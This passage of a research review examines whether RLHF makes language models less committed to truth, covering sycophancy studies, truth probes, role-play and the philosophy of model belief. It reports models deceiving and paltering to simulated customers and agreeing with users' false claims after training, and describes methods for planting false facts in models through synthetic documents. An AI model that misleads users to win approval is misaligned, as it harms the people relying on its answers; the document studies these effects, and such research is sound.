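Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement being true when asked in multiple-choice form, $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user the statement is false, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.01. If it asserts the 90% and 20% statements and denies the others, the index is 0.86. A model that consistently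 lied would also score close to zero, because its claims would still depend on its estimates.

In the main experiment, the model played a shop assistant that could see the features of three products, and the customer wanted one particular feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| Product information given to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
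|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. "Indifference" may be slightly too strong a word, because the trained model still claimed the feature more often when the product had it. The index also rises if a model needs less evidence before making a positive claim. In the example with four statements, a model that asserts all but the 10% statement has an index of 0.35.

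After RLHF, the model paltered more often, meaning that it misled with statements that were literally true, and its paltering did more harm. Paltering lowered the customer's result by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after, on a scale where a purchase without the required feature scores −1 and the cheapest suitable purchase scores 1.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the models on feedback from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. Llama played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. The experiment shows what can happen when raters like good news and can't check a claim, but not how often that happens in ordinary RLHF, where raters see many kinds of request.

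### Does sycophantic training damage calibration?

If a model learns to endorse false answers, its probabilities might become less reliable on other questions too. Sahoo (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The model received a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer placed in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. A comparison model received supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

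On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after the trivia training and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. The sycophantic model's error was not significantly different from the original model's (p = 0.38) or the trivia model's (p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the collapse in the paper's title. After a standard correction fitted on separate questions, the error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the original model.

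Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak. Before training, the model corrected the false answer in two of three sampled prompts, and training lasted only 750 steps. Sahoo calls the starting point a base model but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning, so earlier training may already have affected its calibration. The test questions also contained no suggested answers, and a model could learn to give in to users without changing its probabilities on such questions.

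### What the raters can check

*RLHS* also tested a remedy, a second version of the training in which the simulated customer learned whether the product met its needs before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained one way or the other.

| Result | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
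| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. Training with outcomes also helped beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after training with outcomes. Both versions used the same model and task, so the results are good evidence that what raters can check matters. But raters judging a medical or historical claim may have nothing comparable to a shop's list of product features to check against.

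People often prefer the truth even when they can't check the facts. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to misconceptions from a set of 266. One reply convincingly agreed with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The study assumed that the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, and it gave them no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because a preference model had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096.

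True answers also scored better when they explained the correction. Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, and even on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher only 45% of the time. GPT-4's large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF, described earlier, would fit this pattern if its raters recognised the misconceptions as false.

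Shapira and colleagues tested directly whether the reward gap determines if optimizing for reward makes sycophancy more or less common. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers from an SFT model made sycophancy more common on those questions, and picking from more answers increased it further. The same procedure made answers to the other questions more truthful.

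They also show that subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim stops the optimum from becoming more sycophantic than the reference model. In the Sydney example, this penalty is 0.5 and returns agreement to 40%. However, it requires a detector for false claims during training, so it can't help with a misconception that neither the raters nor the detector can recognise.

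## Do a model's internal signals of truth change along with its answers?

A model's internal signals of truth usually change less than its answers do. In the models researchers have compared, the internal pattern that separates simple true statements from false ones is nearly the same before and after assistant training. Some other kinds of training shift it, including training on thousands of documents that present a falsehood as fact. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF. A pattern that tracks the truth may also have little influence on what a model writes.

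### How to train a truth probe

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A truth probe, like the one that identified Volvo as the maker of the B58 bus, is a small classifier that takes these numbers, not the text, as input. To train a probe, researchers label statements as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They give the statements to the model and record the activations near the end of each one, where they can contain information from the whole sentence.

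The simplest probe subtracts the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The difference is a direction $t$, and for a new statement with activations $h$ the probe gives the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\cdot h+b)}}$$

where the constant $b$ sets the dividing line. Suppose each token had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then $t$ is (2, 0), and $b = -4$ puts the dividing line halfway between the averages. A new statement at (2.5, 4) scores 5 − 4 = 1, a probability of 73%. The second number has no effect, because it didn't differ between true and false statements.

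Researchers usually test a probe on a subject it wasn't trained on. If a probe trained on cities, companies and animals also works on chemical elements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth in all four subjects, but the test doesn't show what it is.

### Probes that trip over "not"

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on three late layers of the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b. They tested the probes on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right.

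| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe unaffected by the word "not" would misclassify a negated statement whenever it classified the original correctly, so it would score roughly 18%. These probes evidently missed much of the word's effect, though not all of it. Extra training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies helped surprisingly little.

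They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains the probe to minimise

$$\bigl(1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\bigr)^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. The probes minimised these terms very well, but they were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest accuracy possible with this method. The probe at the last layer had learned to detect the word "not", giving statements without a negation an average probability of 97% and negated ones 3.5%.

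More varied training sentences would fix that mistake. A harder problem is that the labels have to be beyond dispute, so a probe could learn "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists" and score as well as one that had learned "true", even though these properties differ on popular misconceptions.

Newer probes do better on negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe handles negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating statements did not change the probes' performance, but it made asking the model whether a statement was true less reliable. The probes did tend to do worse as rewording made the statements less like familiar text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a larger failure in models that had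 learned to give wrong answers. A direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly on the original questions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of such questions, where 0.5 is chance.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the others. To test the probes on sycophantic answers, they had the model answer science questions alone, then again after a user who claimed expertise suggested a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. On this test, the AUROC fell to about 0.55.

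That label may be too strong. A model that changes its answer because someone with a doctorate disagrees may have revised its estimate, and a truth probe would then be right not to flag a lie. Still, a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so the activations do contain some sign that the model has deferred to the user. Assistant training also seems to change where in the activations that sign appears. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base models, compared with 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

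### Four conditions for calling a signal a belief

A probe can appear successful for many reasons, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as finding a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each of which an internal representation can meet to varying degrees.

The first requirement is accuracy. The representation should be right about settled questions that the model's training covered, because a model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. The second is coherence. If the representation marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark the negation as false and rewordings of the sentence as true. It should also work for combinations such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is the largest city".

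Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently in geography than in chemistry, but researchers would then have no way to read its representation of truth in a new subject.

The last condition is that the model must rely on the representation when it produces text. Testing this requires an intervention. For example, researchers could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was relying at least partly on the representation.

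Herrmann and Levinstein accept that current models may contain nothing that meets these conditions. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to speak of beliefs. By their standards, Ying and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy but fall short on uniformity when sycophancy is included, and the paraphrase results show a failure of coherence.

### Before and after assistant training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined the internals of the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activations at one token and one layer with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If the swap moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE", that location mattered to the fact.

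The maps of important locations in the base version of Llama and each trained version were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. Training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

For truth, Du and colleagues used the difference between averages and always tested the probe on a subject it hadn't trained on. The table gives their results for Llama. The steering columns show how far adding or subtracting the truth direction moved the instruct model's verdict. A value of 1 would mean complete certainty in the opposite answer.

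| Subject | Instruct model's probe, accuracy | Base model's probe on instruct model, accuracy | Steering with instruct direction | Steering with base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
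| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

A probe trained without the instruct model's activations classified them about as well as a probe trained on them. This is good evidence of accuracy, and of uniformity across simple subjects. The steering results may be evidence of use, but they have another possible explanation. The researchers measured the activations just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly encode which word comes next. Steering along it would then change the answer without changing any estimate of the facts. The umbrella test avoids this problem because its answer is neither of those words.

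The internal direction for refusal changed much more than the one for truth. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the SFT model's direction instead cut them to 36%, and removing the base model's cut them only to 95%. A refusal direction learned from the base model is therefore a poor guide to how the instruct model refuses.

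Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain why the trained models' confidence differs from the base models'. These neurons were a plausible cause because they act much like a temperature setting, and temperature scaling largely repairs the calibration of some RLHF models. But the base and trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the difference in confidence must have another cause.

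None of these results isolates the effect of RLHF, because the SFT version of Llama was trained on Tülu 3, a public collection of examples, and isn't a saved stage from the training of Meta's instruct model.

Studies comparing checkpoints from a single model series suggest that SFT makes the larger internal changes. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that SFT moved the structures it measured farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well a probe of OLMo 2 7B could recover information given in the prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. That study concerns keeping track of a prompt rather than truth, and it warns that comparing stages doesn't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

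### Partisan signals beneath balanced answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell Republican from Democratic text, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.935, and the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. The instruct model therefore encodes partisanship, even though it gave balanced answers to all 84 of Tam's test prompts.

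The base model was less balanced than the instruct model. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the instruct model described the proposal. On the probe's scale, the base model's scores for the 84 prompts ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features were occasionally active in the base model but never in the instruct model.

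Tam then added some of these features to the activations while the models wrote. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described what they were for. Tam concludes that RLHF leaves the partisan structure in place and cuts its connection to the output.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan leanings, because the probe came from the instruct model. The narrower range therefore may not mean that training compressed a political signal. Tam also takes the fact that adding a feature changed the partisan score by the same amount in both models as a sign that the representation still responds. But adding a fixed vector moves the score by a fixed amount in any model, so the equal change doesn't support that reading.

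The instruct model's internal partisan direction also still has some effect on its output. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the model along the whole direction changed its political text and sometimes reversed its stance. Pushing along one of the single features in the new experiment moved the score by at most 1.5, compared with 12 for an equally strong setting of the full direction. The instruct model may just need a harder push than the base model. Tam says that the comparison isolates RLHF, but the instruct model had also gone through SFT.

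### Playing a part

Assistant training may mostly leave the truth signal alone, but role-play could still change it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures and archetypes whose views were partly wrong. For example, Charles Darwin would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. For each of 15 personas, the researchers compared false beliefs the persona would have held with falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

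They trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had the model assert each period belief, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a third test, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Rise" is the change in the probe's score for the falsehoods after training.

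| Training | Rise | Defends the falsehood | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced a convincing character but left the model's internal signals of truth almost unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the model playing Darwin stayed in character when challenged but backed down, admitting that the question was beyond his competence. Models trained this way defended true statements from the persona's era 65% of the time. This is close to how we would expect an actor to behave if he knew his lines were false.

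Open Character Training uses DPO to make a model prefer in-character answers, followed by more SFT on texts in which the character describes itself. It is the closest of the three methods to RLHF, and it had deeper effects. At layer 56, the period beliefs moved 0.20 further towards "true" than the matched falsehoods did. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. But the study doesn't separate the effects of DPO from those of the later SFT, and the internal change was clearer in the 70-billion-parameter model than in Qwen3 8B.

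Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, here harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The figures for emergent misalignment aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from different false statements. The rise of 0.28 is for statements that deny atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them. Even so, it is striking that a model whose training included bad medical advice represents claims about history as closer to true.

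The probe scores agree with the models' behaviour to some extent, but the correlation was only 0.21. Models defended about 7% of the statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They use "belief" as shorthand for the test results.

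### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2025) tried to directly change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, they used synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes many varied documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that take a false claim for granted, for instance that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model then trains on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, the researchers also tried stating the false claim in a persuasive prompt.

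Both methods made Llama 3.3 70B use most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Standard truth probes on layer 35 also gave similar results for both methods, tending to classify the planted fact as true and the real one as false, except for the most absurd claims. But when a second model generated objections to the false facts, the prompted model often stopped asserting them, while the model trained on documents usually kept asserting them. A truth probe can therefore classify a claim as true even though the model will drop it after a few objections.

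In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on layer 15 to tell the planted falsehoods from the planted truths, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

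Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may still believe planted facts even if a probe can tell them from true ones. Their probe relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Models also treated some planted beliefs inconsistently. One trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

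Document training and in-character SFT seem to give opposite results, although both train a model to predict supplied text. A plausible reason is that the documents present the claim as a fact about the world, while the in-character answers attribute it to someone who might be wrong. The amount of training data may also matter, since the personas had 300 examples each and the planted facts had 40,000 documents. The two studies can't separate these explanations.

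A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts. A special tag before each document stated the fact, so that the model would learn to accept any new fact placed there. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded these answers then raised the share further on several tests.

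Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden doubt with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the tag contained a falsehood. In the trained models, they appeared no more often than for a true fact. Yet these models gave in to objections more easily than models trained on documents about one particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger also caution that rewarding a model for seeming to believe something makes that measure of belief less trustworthy. The same caution applies to any RLHF reward that favours sincere-sounding answers.

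### Information the model may not use

A probe is trained to be accurate, so its output can differ from anything the model itself relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. Someone could forecast very well just by reversing his predictions, but those forecasts wouldn't be what the uncle believes or relies on when he buys shares.

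Ying and colleagues found a possible case of this in Llama. Pushing activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction, which best fits the idea of a single sense of truth, made its answers slightly worse. Researchers may therefore be able to read the general direction without the model using it to reach an answer.

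Conversely, the information can stay the same while its effect on the output changes. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked OLMo 2 32B whether social media posts were true, varying only the poster's job. A probe could identify the job with almost 100% accuracy in the base model and after SFT, DPO and the final stage. But a lower-status job such as line cook made a verdict of "false" slightly less likely in the base model and slightly more likely after SFT.

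Both effects were under one percentage point, but they held up on 400 new claims, for which the researchers had fixed their predictions in advance. To find the cause, the researchers added the internal direction for a lower-status job to the model's activations. This pushed the base model towards "true" and the SFT model towards "false", and the push towards "false" roughly doubled over the later stages. DPO and the final stage strengthened a reversal that SFT had begun, while a probe for the poster's job would have shown no change.

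## Can training for truthful answers turn a text predictor into a believer?

Training for truthful answers might turn a text predictor into a believer, but ordinary RLHF is a doubtful way to do it. The main argument that such training could work is that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, and that rewarding truthful answers can give a model's internal states this property. In RLHF, however, raters reward what seems true to them, along with many things besides truth. Some philosophers think a model could acquire beliefs just by learning to predict text, while others deny that either kind of training is enough.

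### Why a true picture of the world may not be a belief

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) begin by rejecting a simpler argument for saying that models have beliefs. According to this argument, a chat model knows that Paris is the capital of France because it reliably says so, and knowing something entails believing it. But reliable answers don't establish that the model knows anything. It may only carry information, as a dictionary does, or as snow does when tracks show which animals have passed. We can learn facts from both, though neither knows them.

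They then assume, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states do represent the world. Their own argument has six steps:

1. A belief is defective if it is false.
2. What counts as a defect in a model's internal states depends on what training shaped them to do.
3. Pretraining shapes them to help predict text, so a false state that helps prediction isn't defective.
4. The states of a base model are therefore not beliefs, even if they represent the world accurately.
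5. RLHF can reward truthful answers, which shapes the states to contribute to truthfulness.
6. False states are then defective, so the states of a model trained this way can be beliefs.

The contrast between believing and imagining supports the first step. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, while someone who only imagines it has not. Both states represent the same situation, so something other than content must make one of them a belief. Philosophers often describe this difference by saying that belief aims at truth.

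Steps 3 and 4 are more surprising, because a model that predicts text well may have built a detailed internal model of the world. Hofweber and colleagues accept this but deny that having such a model amounts to belief. Suppose a base model could best predict a collection of old stories by representing the sun as circling the earth, because the characters talk that way and representing the true motion takes more computation. The representation would be false, but it would do what training shaped it to do. A true representation would likewise be correct only because it helped with prediction.

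Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs but that fine-tuned models "might well" have them. A model does not have to be right most of the time to have beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a similar point about prey animals in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. These animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack, but their alarm states still represent predators.

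RLHF is also only one of the routes to belief that Hofweber and colleagues describe. A model could get information about the world through a camera, or developers could train it on text chosen for being true. Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough. Supervised fine-tuning might count as training on text chosen for being true, since the contractors who wrote example answers for InstructGPT were presumably trying to get their facts right. A base model trained on text that its developers had filtered for accuracy would be a borderline case.

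If the argument works, a model trained for truthfulness is at fault when it has contradictory states, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. The same standard doesn't apply to a base model, which was trained to predict web pages that contradict each other. An assistant has gone through both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell whether its contradictions are failures of rationality or were copied from the pretraining text.

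### Do raters reward truth or their own opinions?

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection to step 5 that human feedback connects the model to the raters' beliefs, which may be false.

Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions and always prefer the answer they think is true. They are right about 90 of the questions and share a misconception about the other 10. A model that always told the truth would win their approval 90 times, while one that always gave the raters' opinion would win it 100 times, because the raters reward false answers to the 10 questions they are wrong about. If the reward determines what the model's states are for, they seem to be for matching the raters' opinions.

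*Are Language Models Rational?* replies that human minds face a similar problem. Our senses show us how things appear, and philosophers have long argued about whether this lets us know how things really are. If beliefs based on appearances can still aim at truth, then perhaps states shaped by raters' opinions can too.

This shows that indirect contact with the world doesn't rule out belief, but people have ways to discover their mistakes. When a stick in water looks bent, we can pull it out and check. Mistaken beliefs also tend to have consequences, such as a missed train. In ordinary RLHF, a false answer that convinces the rater keeps its reward regardless of what happens later.

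The argument is therefore stronger for training that includes a check on the facts, such as RLVR or the version of *RLHS* in which feedback came after the outcome. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, the case that a model trained with RLVR on mathematics has beliefs about mathematics may be stronger than the case that a chat model has beliefs about history. But RLVR usually checks only the final answer, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that false statements made on the way to a right answer can gain probability.

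Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. Hofweber and colleagues require only that truth become part of the standard, which may be too weak. A historical novelist's readers, for example, may complain about errors but also want drama. Accuracy is part of what makes the novel good, but an invented scene doesn't mean the novelist has a false belief. A false belief is defective whatever its benefits, as with the confident chef.

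Truth counts in RLHF, but so does everything else that raters like, and those other qualities can outweigh a reply's falsehood. For example, Claude 2's preference model favoured sycophantic replies over bare corrections.

The reward also applies only to what the model writes, so more truthful answers don't necessarily come from more accurate internal states. For example, a model might learn to say "I don't know" whenever a name is unfamiliar. Its answers become more truthful, but the internal state that produces them is not a view about the person named. At most, the argument applies to states that make answers true by being accurate themselves.

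### Can a training history give a state a purpose?

Step 2 assumes that a state's history can determine its function, an idea from the philosophy of biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why natural selection favoured animals with hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump is defective even though nobody designed it. Teleosemantic theories apply this reasoning to mental states, using a state's function to explain what it represents and when it is mistaken.

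The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback can give behaviour a purpose, as natural selection does, so his account can apply to language models even though they did not evolve biologically. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies it to base models and models trained with RLHF. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people had heard and most texts still named Warsaw as the capital. A base model that continued "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would succeed at its task, because that would still be the most probable word. A model trained with RLHF to answer truthfully would fail at its task if it gave the same answer.

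The paper's reason is that human feedback can penalize an answer for being false, whereas pretraining can't penalize a probable continuation for that. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. They distinguish a model's immediate function of predicting the next token from further functions it performs by doing so, such as stating facts correctly. They also think that a prompt with a few worked examples can give even a base model such a further function, but only while the prompt lasts.

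There is an unsettled dispute in biology about how to describe such functions. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. On Shea's account, the frog's task is to catch flies or food, because food kept the habit going. Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, held that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving things. If an animal snaps at a drifting speck, it has made a mistake on Shea's account, but on Neander's it has perceived the speck accurately.

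The same choice arises for RLHF. One could say that the model's states are for tracking the truth, or for tracking whatever looks true to a rater. A false answer that looks true to the rater earns the full reward, whereas a speck that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog. This difference weakens the comparison with food, which might seem to favour truth on Shea's account. The rater's approval directly reinforces the model's behaviour, and truth matters only because it often explains the approval. Defenders of the argument can reply that this is explanation enough, since raters insensitive to truth would have trained a very different model. That reply is reasonable for facts the raters know or can check, but it fails for misconceptions they share.

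Another difference from biology is that genetic mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that improves its score. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this doesn't matter, because both processes retain what works and so separate success from failure.

A harder problem for the historical account is that two identical models could have different histories. Suppose that, by an extraordinary coincidence, a base model ended pretraining with exactly the same parameters as a model trained for truthfulness. The two would have the same activations and give the same probabilities for every prompt, but according to the historical account only the second could have beliefs. Donald Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate of a person that forms by chance and has no past, raises the same problem. Some philosophers accept that the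 duplicate has no beliefs, and others take the case as a reason to reject historical accounts.

The problem is less remote for language models than for people, because assistant training left the internal signal of truth nearly unchanged in the models that Du and colleagues compared. On the historical account, a state could therefore become a belief with hardly any change in its structure. Anyone who attributes beliefs mainly to predict behaviour will find this odd. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, for example, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether attributing a degree of belief to a model helps to predict its answers, a test that does not depend on training history.

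### A predictor may already need the truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that we cannot infer how a system does something from what it is trained to do. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may do so partly by keeping track of what is true.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could nevertheless use a probe to determine from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they altered the activations to change how the model represented a square, its predictions about the next move changed accordingly. The model evidently used its representation of the board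 to predict the next token.

Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this. They would say the model's representation of a square is correct if it helps predict moves, whether or not it matches the board. So the disagreement is about whether truth can be the standard for a state when truth is only a means to something else.

Human evolution suggests that training for truthful answers can turn a text predictor into a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and that people came to track the truth as a by-product, at least in some domains. If a state couldn't be a belief because its accuracy was only a means to an end, human beliefs might not qualify either. Hofweber and colleagues might answer that people also learn directly from the world during their lives. But much of that learning also depends on results, such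 as whether we found food where we expected it.

A more plausible rule is that a state should be judged by its truth if it normally performs its function by being true. A model's representation of an Othello square seems to meet this condition, since a wrong representation usually makes predictions worse and helps only by luck. This is the most serious gap in the argument against beliefs in base models, because closing it seems to require a rule that would also count against people having beliefs.

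Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that base models have beliefs. In some environments there is little pressure to form accurate beliefs, and in others it is better to react without forming any. Whether predicting text is like either of these is mostly an empirical question. Their proposed conditions for belief, which include accuracy and use, concern what a representation does now rather than which reward produced it.

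Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have robust internal representations, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, a requirement that RLHF's defenders tend to leave out. A model's outputs would have to be consistent enough that the best explanation for them is that the model is pursuing goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such consistency in games but call it inconclusive. If they are right, training for truthful answers could supply a standard of correctness without giving the model beliefs.

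### The case for going the whole way

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the much bolder view that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them.

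This is close to the argument that Hofweber and colleagues reject with the dictionary example. In their defence, Cappelen and Dever offer evidence of knowledge rather than a definition of it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, although an innocent person could be in the same position. Correct answers are evidence of knowledge in the same way, and a sceptic has to give a specific reason to discount them. One could add that a dictionary doesn't understand a question or correct itself when someone points out an error.

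But the same kind of evidence can count against belief. If a person gave up an answer as easily as Claude 1.3 did when challenged, we would hesitate to say that they had believed it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what communicative intentions could be if ChatGPT has them.

Cappelen and Dever also explain how a model could come to aim at truth without RLHF. Most people who write factual text are trying to say something true. Millions of them, writing separately, produced a largely true body of text, and training on it produced a model that writes largely true text. During training, network settings that scored well persisted while others faded, which gave the model a developmental history somewhat like evolution. Cappelen and Dever conclude that this history gave the model the aim of tracking truth.

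Hofweber and colleagues would object that largely true text isn't enough unless someone chose it for its truth. The more basic difficulty is that pretraining rewards predicting what authors wrote, whatever they intended. Their intentions explain why predicting the text usually produces true statements, but when the text is false, pretraining still rewards predicting it. The system could still track truth as a means to prediction, but this training makes truth an unlikely aim for the system as a whole.

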